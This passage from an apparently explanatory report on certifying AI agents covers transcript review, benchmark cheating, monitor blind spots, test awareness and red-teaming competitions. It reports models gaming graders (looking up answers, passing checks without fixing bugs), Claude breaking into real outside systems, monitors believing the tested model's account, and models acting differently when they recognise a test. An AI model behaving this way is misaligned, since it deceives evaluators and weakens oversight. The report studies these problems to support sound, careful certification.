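Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, another government tester, analysed 6,390 test transcripts, slightly more than the shop's batch. Many were dozens of pages long. The researchers found faulty tools as well as problems with the models' behaviour. The institute has since worked with CAISI and others on a guide to building and validating AI reviewers. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* announced the guide along with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for the same purpose.

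### The cheating that CAISI found

CAISI ran its reviewers on logs from its earlier tests of coding and hacking ability. The table lists cases in which a model cheated successfully.

| Tests | How the model cheated | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software bugs) | Looked up newer code in which someone had already fixed the bug | o3: 2 |
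| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the checks but didn't properly fix the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks on known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | At least five models, on several tasks |

The original graders had recorded all of these as successes because they checked only the result. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially written request, but it instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so it gave the model credit. Final-state grading would likewise pass the shop's agent if it paid a correct refund without checking who the customer was.

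People reviewed every successful case that CAISI reported, so the cases are probably genuine. The totals may be too low, though. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cheating, and it doesn't describe any human check of the transcripts that the reviewer models didn't flag. The logs also covered different models and different numbers of attempts, so the table can't show which model cheats most.

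Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench comparison tried to guess an answer at least once, and none of the guesses was right. CAISI mentions human validation only for the successful cases, so the counts of failed attempts are less certain.

### What Anthropic's first search missed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, Anthropic's Claude models try to break into a fictional company's computers, usually without an internet connection. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations'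 systems.

Anthropic identified all three incidents within about a day of starting. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had noticed that the internet connection was open, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

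Reading a sample by hand would almost certainly have missed the incidents too. They occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 300 would have had a 1.3% chance of including even one. For a 95% chance, people would have had to read about 55,000 runs.

In September, Anthropic published a revised account with one more incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January 2026. The first review had never included the transcript of this incident. Anthropic had many transcripts to search and wanted to disclose quickly, so it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents look for the relevant material. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator.

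The 141,006 runs were therefore only the ones the search had found. A certifier who asks an AI model to find the relevant tests and then review them can make the same mistake, and even a perfect review of the selected transcripts won't reveal it. This is another reason to obtain the complete list of tests before the review starts.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

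Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A process that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it set up the wider search. And Claude reviewed only what the first scan had flagged, so it would have missed an incident without any of the signs of internet access.

### When the reviewer believes the tested model

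In its September account, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had written that Claude attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of the exercise, as Claude often stated in its written reasoning. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It now thinks it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

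An AI monitor made a similar mistake when Anthropic ran it on the transcript of the most serious incident. The monitor flagged almost none of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. In another incident, the monitor flagged the harm only because the tested model had described it in its reasoning. A certifier can run the reviewer model once with the reasoning and once without it, and have a person read any transcript flagged in either run.

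Anthropic used AI graders throughout this investigation and could not check all of their output by hand. It is most confident in comparisons, such as whether a behaviour became more common after a change to the transcript, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often be so in both conditions. It advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader, and the pass rate on a certificate is an absolute rate.

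### Six days with OpenAI's records

Outsiders attempted a review of this kind in the summer of 2026, after the incident that prompted Anthropic's search. Two staff members from METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

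The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, METR used a separate, large archive of messages that the agents had written. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its source transcript. Fifteen concerned the main attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

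OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, including some duplicates, which brought the total to about 1,300. It chose them with a simple search that it explained to the investigators. In a new sample of 100 messages, AI agents working for METR found the exact action behind 93 and a likely source for another six. METR estimates that the final set held slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity, since many transcripts had small gaps.

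A certifier can run the same check wherever a second record exists. The shop's test payment system, for example, has its own list of refunds. If the certifier picks 100 refunds from that list and finds only 30 of them in the transcripts, the batch is badly incomplete.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour. For each relevant passage, they wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches.

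The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for one kind of behaviour found 96 transcripts but missed cases the investigators already knew about. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

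METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer to look at the same conduct, it replied that the first may have made it sound too concerning. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

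### Two graders with the same blind spot

If a reviewer model and the original grader tend to make the same mistakes, a second review may add very little. The share of failures that both miss is:

missed by both = first grader's miss rate × share of those misses that the second grader also misses

Suppose two graders each miss 20% of real failures. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the failures that the first missed, so together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are fully correlated, the second misses every failure that the first missed, so together they miss 20%. In a batch with 200 real failures, 8 would go undetected in the first case and 40 in the second.

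The certifier can't tell these situations apart by looking at how often the graders agree that a transcript is a pass, because they also agree when both miss a failure.

The overlap between reviewers' errors can be large. In the Jev study described earlier, two classifiers missed the same cases about five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. They were reading short responses, so the overlap may be larger or smaller for general-purpose models that review agent transcripts. METR's and Anthropic's experiences suggest that overlap could arise when several reviewers believe the same misleading account by the tested model, but neither organisation measured how often different reviewers share an error.

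The next table shows how much this matters for a review with three models. It assumes that 100 of the shop's 5,718 recorded passes are missed failures, and that each reviewer model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable transcripts. These figures are invented. The hours assume that a person takes ten minutes to check each flagged transcript.

| When a person reads the transcript | Missed failures found (of 100) | False alarms | Hours of human checking |
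|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three independent reviewers flags it | 99 | 801 | 150 |
| At least two of them flag it | 90 | 41 | 22 |
| All three flag it | 51 | 1 | 9 |
| Three reviewers make identical errors (any rule) | 80 | 281 | 60 |

If reviewers make independent errors, the certifier can choose between finding almost everything and saving time. Extra reviewers who all make the same errors cost money and find nothing new. Real reviewers' errors will usually overlap in part.

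### Reducing and measuring shared errors

One remedy is to use models from different companies, which are trained differently and so may make different mistakes. CAISI found that combining several reviewer models reduced the effect of occasional errors by any one of them. This is good evidence that the method helps with scattered errors, but it doesn't show that the method helps when the models make the same error. In the Jev study, models from two other companies both missed most of the failures that Jev had missed, although the human labels there were doubtful. The METR and Anthropic cases don't show whether using another company's model prevents shared errors, because METR's reviewer was one of the models under investigation and Anthropic's monitor was another Claude model.

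Using different models won't help if they all receive the same faulty information. If the prompt gives the limit as "$200 per refund", or the transcript has no tool calls, every reviewer model is likely to pass the coat test. CAISI's reviewers improved when they received the intended solutions, and adding a fourth model would not have had the same effect. A certifier should therefore write its own review prompt from the standard and the product's rules instead of reusing the tester's.

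Another remedy is to mix unmarked known failures into the batch and count how many the reviewer models catch. (Planting a flaw in the product tests the red team instead.) METR learned that its search was unreliable when it missed known cases, and Anthropic's wider search passed a small version of the same test. If the models catch 59 out of 59 known failures, the clean-sample rule puts their miss rate below 5% for failures of that kind.

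The choice of known failures can make this result look too good. A certifier might use failures that people confirmed in earlier reviews, much as CAISI reuses its stored human labels. But if those people read only what AI reviewers had flagged, the collection contains only failures that AI reviewers had already caught. The certifier should add failures found in other ways, such as through customer complaints or human reading, and altered copies of good transcripts like those in the refund-desk experiment.

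Known failures also can't reveal kinds of failure nobody has thought of. To find those, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts that no reviewer model flagged, using the sample sizes given earlier. FAR.AI discovered its grader's high miss rate only because people had labelled passes as well as failures. A sample read by people is likely to miss very rare events like Anthropic's six runs, so the certifier needs both the sample and the AI review.

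Human reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag by mistake. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, including ones that a model can pass by cheating. In some cases its reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A certifier whose staff read hundreds of false alarms for every real failure faces the same risk. It can reduce that risk by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person re-check a random sample of them.

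## How can a certifier tell that the tests were run as described?

Re-grading the transcripts can't show whether they came from the product on sale or whether the tester handed over all of them. To find out, the certifier has to compare them with evidence from outside the batch.

### How a batch with correct verdicts can mislead

| What the tester did | Trace it may leave | What the certifier should demand |
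|---|---|---|
| Tested a different model version from the one on sale | Model name or date in the test logs doesn't match the live product | Release history, and raw logs showing the model version for each call |
| Tested with different safeguards | System prompt, filters or tool permissions differ from the live ones | Dated configuration files for the test system and the live system |
| Counted crashed runs as passes | Empty replies, error codes, unusually short runs | Raw logs with error messages, and the written rule for handling crashes |
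| Repeated failed runs until they passed | Several runs of one test, gaps in the run numbers | List of every run, including retries |
| Left out unfavourable runs | Fewer tests than planned, more computing use than the batch explains | Test plan dated before the first run, and the model provider's usage records |
| Invented records | Repeated wording, impossible timings, no matching entries elsewhere | Records that other companies hold, such as the model provider's request log |

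These problems can be large enough to change a certifier's decision. Suppose the connection timed out before the agent replied in 200 of the online shop's 610 prompt-injection tests. The grader recorded these tests as passes because the agent did nothing wrong in them. The 31 recorded failures then came from only 410 working tests, so the failure rate is 7.6% instead of 5.1%.

Retries can distort the results even more. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the tester reruns each test in which it succeeds, keeping only the last run. With one rerun, the recorded success rate falls to 4%. With up to two, it falls to 0.8%. Every transcript and verdict the certifier receives is still genuine.

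The tester may not have meant to deceive anyone. It may have repeated a test because the failure looked like a glitch, or it may not have known how its own system was set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the open internet connection in the four break-ins described earlier to a configuration error. The test instructions had told Claude it was offline. The UK AI Security Institute once ran a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. Failing such a test is no evidence that a model lacks the skill.

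### What testers usually disclose

Published results rarely come with enough documentation to rule these problems out. Evaluation Cards, a public database from the EvalEval research project, collects test results for thousands of models, but only about 3% of its scores have complete documentation of the test setup. The database mostly covers public benchmarks, so this figure doesn't show how well vendors document tests for a certificate. Unlike a reader of published scores, a certifier can also refuse to certify until the vendor provides the documents.

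*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this information. The form covers who the testers are, what expertise they have, what they tested, and how. It also covers what access they had (including whether the product's safeguards were on), how much time and computing power they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Finally, it lists "obsolescence criteria", the changes to the product that would make the result out of date.

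The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, against this form. Only seven stated what access and resources the testers had. Only three described how the developer had selected or contracted people, and these descriptions mostly covered the volunteers or workers who provided a human comparison, not the testers. None stated obsolescence criteria. The researchers also examined 21 rules and company policies, and only 2 of them call for disclosure of access and resources.

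The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a completed form may contain false statements. The form helps a certifier mainly by committing the tester to specific answers before any checking starts. If the form gives a model version and a number of runs, the certifier can look for evidence that either is wrong.

### Reading the logs

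The easiest way for a certifier to check that the tests were run as described is to review the raw logs. The later checks are stronger because each leaves the tester with less control over the evidence.

A program can list every test that ran more than once, every empty reply and every run whose model version differs from the one on the form. AI reviewers can search the rest for less obvious problems, though they have the weaknesses described earlier. The certifier should then check the totals against a second record, as METR did. If the shop's tester ran 7,000 tests and handed over only 5,835, the usage records of the company that hosts the underlying model would show the difference. Some of the extra conversations might be trial runs the tester did while writing its scripts, but the certifier needs to see those transcripts before accepting that explanation.

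Reviewing the logs works well for catching carelessness but less well for catching fraud, because a tester who can invent a transcript can also invent its timestamp and model version.

### Running some of the tests again

A certifier can get new evidence by re-running a random sample of the batch on the live product. It grades the results exactly as the tester did, because with a stricter grader it may mistake a difference in grading for a difference in the product.

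When a certifier re-runs the tests, the results won't match exactly even if the tester was honest. A language model's output is partly random, so the model may withstand an attack in one run and fail in the next. If the vendor reports 8 failures in 400 tests (2%), and the certifier re-runs 100 of them and sees 6 failures (6%), the certifier's rate is three times as high but is based on only six failures.

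Both figures are uncertain. At 95% confidence, 8 in 400 is compatible with a true rate between 0.9% and 3.9%, and 6 in 100 with a rate between 2.2% and 12.6%. These ranges overlap, but that doesn't show that the results agree, so the certifier has to test the difference directly.

There were 14 failures in 500 runs altogether. If the tester and the certifier ran the same system in the same way, each failure was equally likely to turn up in any of the 500 runs, so about a fifth of the failures (2.8) should be among the certifier's 100. The chance of finding six or more there is:

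P(6 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × C(400, 14 − k) ÷ C(500, 14), for k from 6 to 14

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This calculation, called Fisher's exact test, gives about 4.2%. It suits small counts better than the usual approximations. The two rates differ by 4 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 10.6 points.

A result this unusual justifies further questions but doesn't prove that the vendor misreported anything. As with the clean samples, a certifier who makes this comparison in all 14 categories may well see at least one such result by luck. The certifier should therefore decide beforehand how to follow up on a suspicious result, such as by running the other 300 tests and judging them separately. If 18 of those 300 also fail, the chance of a gap that large between identical systems is about 0.5%, so luck is no longer a reasonable explanation.

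The transcripts may then show the cause. For example, if all the new failures involve an uploaded receipt, and the vendor's transcripts show a filter blocking the receipts before the agent read them, the tester probably had a safeguard switched on that the live product lacks.

A re-run can produce no suspicious result even when the vendor has understated the failure rate. If the live agent's true failure rate were 4%, twice what the vendor reported, 100 runs would produce six or more failures only about one time in five. A re-run is much better at exposing heavy use of retries. In the earlier example, where two repeats reduced a 20% failure rate to 0.8%, the certifier would expect about 20 failures in 100 runs.

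The certifier can't re-run tests that the tester removed from the list. But if the tester removed tests because the agent had failed them, the agent will have passed some of the remaining tests by luck. It will fail some of these the next time, so the re-run may still show a higher failure rate than the batch does.

### Watching a run

A certifier that witnesses a run sees what a transcript leaves out. It can inspect the configuration before the tests start, count the crashes and retries as they happen, and copy the logs before anyone can edit them. Its representative can then sign an attestation, a statement that a particular test ran on a particular system.

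Watching a test session works only if the certifier chooses the tests and announces them late, so that the vendor can't rehearse. The certifier should also send a few of the same tests through an ordinary customer account, because the vendor may have prepared a special copy of the agent for the visit. One well-run session doesn't show that the other 5,000 tests were run the same way, although a close match between the witnessed results and the batch's results makes that more likely.

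Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed reported tension between commercial pressure to release quickly and the time that outside testers need. They said this tension extends to which version of the model testers can use at each stage. A certifier who witnesses a test run two weeks before launch should therefore check that the vendor released the same version it saw tested.

### Tests the vendor hasn't seen

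A vendor can prepare for any test it has seen. If it has patched the agent against the exact wording of the shop's 420 refund tests, the agent will do very well in both a re-run and a witnessed run. The certifier needs new tests to detect the patching, but the agent may do worse on those because they are harder than the old ones.

The certifier can avoid that problem by writing 200 tests, giving the vendor 100 chosen at random and keeping the rest secret. Because the split is random, neither half should be much harder than the other. Suppose that after the vendor's fixes, the agent fails 1 of the 100 tests the vendor has seen and 9 of the 100 it hasn't. If the fixes had worked equally well on both halves, the chance of nine or more of the ten failures falling in the secret half would be about 1%. The vendor has probably fixed the agent's answers to particular prompts without fixing the underlying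 weakness.

Secret tests also expose invented results, because the vendor can't know which results to invent. But once the certifier has run the tests on the vendor's system, the vendor can read them in its logs. A certifier that retests every quarter has to keep writing new tests or run them where the vendor can't read them.

### Hashes and signed logs

Several computer security techniques make records harder to falsify. The simplest uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

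For the shop's batch, the procedure could be:

1. Before testing starts, the tester calculates a hash of the full list of tests and sends it to the certifier. The list itself stays private.
2. After each run, the tester calculates a hash from the new transcript and the previous hash. This links the transcripts in a chain, so removing or editing one changes every later hash.
3. The tester sends the latest hash to the certifier every hour.
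4. When the batch arrives, the certifier recalculates all the hashes and compares them with the ones it received.

The third step is essential. A tester who keeps the whole chain to itself can delete an embarrassing run and recalculate everything after it.

A digital signature adds proof of who produced a record. The tester signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a draft of a common format for signed agent transcripts that includes messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. Signed records can also go into a transparency log, a public register that allows additions but no deletions, so that a vendor can't show one version to the certifier and another to a buyer.

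Hashes and signatures protect a record only after someone has created it. If the tester invents a transcript and signs it immediately, the hash and the signature will both be valid.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment helps a certifier check that the tests were run as described. It is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. When it starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hashes with a key that nobody can extract. The certifier can check that signature remotely to learn which software is running.

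Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a test in which the vendor and the auditor don't have to trust each other. It works as follows:

1. The secure environment starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement that links the public key to the image.
2. The vendor and the auditor each check the statement. The vendor then encrypts its model for that environment, and the auditor encrypts its test program and test data.
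3. The environment decrypts everything, calculates the hashes and runs the tests. The vendor never sees the tests, and the auditor never sees the model.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the program and the data to the overall result. The environment publishes it in a transparency log.
5. When a customer later uses the product, another secure environment checks that the model has the same hash. Each reply can come with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

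This would solve the certifier's problem with secret tests and show whether the vendor had changed the model after testing. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and the compression probably explains part of that gap.

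The secure run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The 21.7 times given in the paper's summary compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor without the secure environment. If the shop's 5,835 tests averaged 3,000 tokens each, the secure run would cost about $1,000 instead of $21. Most certifiers could afford that, but the prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, so one machine would need about 110 days for work that takes the graphics chip one day. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with secure environments would reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

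The guarantee also depends on the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have broken into several such systems. Hashes from the start of a run don't show what happens later. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment from the US research organisation MITRE, therefore covers three layers of evidence: the hardware and its firmware, the software image, and the software's behaviour while it runs.

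The shop probably rents its agent's language model from another company and doesn't have the model file, so it couldn't load the model into a secure environment without that company's help. The agent's refund tool and customer database may also run on other machines, which the chip's signature doesn't cover.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can let the certifier check the results mathematically instead of trusting the hardware. The vendor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, similar to a hash, so that it can't substitute another model later. It then runs the model on the test inputs and generates a proof that the outputs came from the committed model. The certifier can verify the proof without seeing the model.

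In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined proofs of this kind into a verifiable statement that a private model had achieved a stated score on public inputs, and demonstrated the method on a sample of real models. Generating the proofs takes a lot of computation, and Schnabl and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which is already slow. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites a version for large language models called zkLLM. For a batch of long agent conversations, a certifier would also need proof of what the tools returned and how the grader reached its verdicts.

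### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to standardize the format of hardware evidence about AI agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026), which manages open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of TRACE. The TRACE software had almost 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but download counts include automated installations and don't show how many companies use it.

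The format combines several existing standards, as Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, explains. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1*, the developer preview from June 2026, contains:

- the model's name and version, and a hash of the model itself
- the type of secure hardware and a hash of the software running in it
- a hash of the policy that the agent had to follow, and whether the system enforced it
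- the number of tool calls and a hash of the tool-call transcript
- a link to an entry in a public register

TRACE is for agents in everyday use, but a certifier could ask for the same kind of records from the tests. If the model and policy hashes in the test records match those from the live product, the vendor has tested the version it sells. The preview version of TRACE supports secure hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and its developers warned that the format might change before version 1.0.

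In the coat test, such a record would list three tool calls, and the certifier could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the tool log. But the record would contain no warning that three refunds of $160 broke the shop's rule. If the vendor had written the policy as "$200 per refund", the certifier could correctly confirm from the record that the system enforced this policy, even though the policy was wrong.

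Methods based on hashes, signatures, secure hardware or proofs can show that a record is unaltered or that it came from a particular system, but none of them can show that the test was any good. A vendor could run a thousand weak attacks on the right agent, and every record would be valid. It could also run the whole batch five times and submit only the best set of valid records, unless it has to register each run before starting it.

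### When the model recognises the test

A test can also run exactly as described and still give a misleading picture of how the product behaves in use, because recent models often recognise tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news summary of the report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

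A model that wonders whether it is being tested may still behave normally. Anthropic looked for a connection between test awareness and behavior in its own audit of Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts. Anthropic did not report how much those choices changed the results, or whether they made the model look safer.

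A reviewer often can't tell from the transcript whether the model recognized that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one artificial and rather obvious test, and the author calls the findings tentative.

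A certifier could copy the experiment by telling the agent, in a random half of its tests, that it is being tested. If the agent fails less often when told, its behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, and the pass rate probably overstates its safety. If telling the agent makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the tests anyway.

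## How hard did the testers try?

The online shop's agent failed 6 of its 420 refund tests, or 1.4%. The rate may be this low because the attacks were weak, as with the simulated customers who gave up at the first refusal, rather than because the agent was careful. The results table can't show which. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. The value of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how strong the attack was, while a genuine failure counts whoever found it.

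### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try. The chance that it works at least once in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% over 10 tries, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. A fraudster needs only one success, and another try takes almost no effort.

This makes resistance to a persistent attacker very hard to demonstrate. If the shop wants a fraudster with 100 tries to have less than a 5% chance of success, the failure rate per try must be below about 0.05%. By the clean-sample rule, the tester would need about 5,840 tries without a failure to show this for a single attack, about as many tests as in the shop's whole batch.

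The formula assumes that every try has the same independent chance of working, which may not be true. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks once each and one succeeds. Perhaps each attack works 1% of the time, and a patient fraudster could succeed with any of them. Or perhaps one attack always works and the other 99 never do, and the vendor has a single hole to fix. To find out which, the tester has to rerun the attacks, including the ones that failed.

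### The Gray Swan competitions

Some of the best evidence on persistent attackers comes from public competitions. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes against 22 models. The 44 target behaviours included revealing confidential data and misusing a simulated tool.

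The success rate per attempt ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. More than 98% of attempts against the Claude model failed, about the same share as in the refund tests of the shop's agent. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, reports that participants succeeded against every model on every behaviour. They made an average of about 1,900 attempts for each combination of model and behaviour, while the shop's tester ran about 417 tests per category.

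The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models misbehaved on 20% to 60% of them. With ten, most models misbehaved on close to 100%. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the result shows how quickly an agent can fail once attackers share what works, not how long a beginner would need.

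*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, which had 464 participants and 13 models and concentrated on prompt injection. An attack counted only if the agent's final reply met certain criteria, which usually included hiding the attack from the user. The results show how much the unit of counting matters.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
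|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Behaviours with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable by the first rate but about three times as vulnerable by the second. A third rate counts only the attacks that participants submitted for judging. They could try an attack privately first, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

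The rate per behaviour can only rise as testers make more attempts, so it is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The rate per attempt doesn't show which behaviours the model guards against poorly. If all 37 behaviours had been equally difficult and participants had tried them equally often, a 0.5% success rate would have produced at least one success against Claude on about 30 of them. Participants succeeded on only 13, so their successes were concentrated on a minority of behaviours.

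CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which discusses this later competition, says security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to the target. It also reports that attacks developed against robust models often work on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude. A tester who reuses attacks collected from weak models may therefore find almost nothing wrong with a stronger agent that still has serious weaknesses.

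These models are all old now, but the competitions continue. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists more rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week public contest against agents in their production software.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. A fair comparison requires "conceptual coherence", meaning that it makes sense to compare the two probabilities, and "measurement validity", meaning that each rate accurately measures the probability it estimates. They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares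 two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

One of their examples is a study that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, the automated search method described earlier. The new attack got 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while GCG got one try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

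The researchers also tested whether repeating a request would work without any attack technique. They sent each of 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with its output set to be highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but simple repetition did about as well as some sophisticated attacks.

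Validity can fail if the test goals are wrong. In one set of ten requests that supposedly violated OpenAI's policy on political activities, the researchers judged two clearly acceptable to comply with and seven borderline. Validity also fails if the grader is more accurate on one system than on the other.

If the tester gave each attack two tries in the first quarter and only one in the second, the shop's failure rate could fall from 2.0% to 1.0% without any change to the agent, and the drop would look like progress. Conditions can also differ within one competition. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, which may have inflated its success rate.

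### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Many testers use a fixed list of known attacks because this takes few resources and is easy to repeat. An adaptive attacker instead studies how the system responds and changes the attack to get around its defences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard list of attacks with an adaptive search on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive search used automated methods that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved on the best ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that rearrange or mark up the model's instructions, attack success rates were as low as 1% with the standard list and above 95% with the adaptive search. For a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose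 from 2% to 96%.

Human attackers did better still. The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares many people's combined efforts with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

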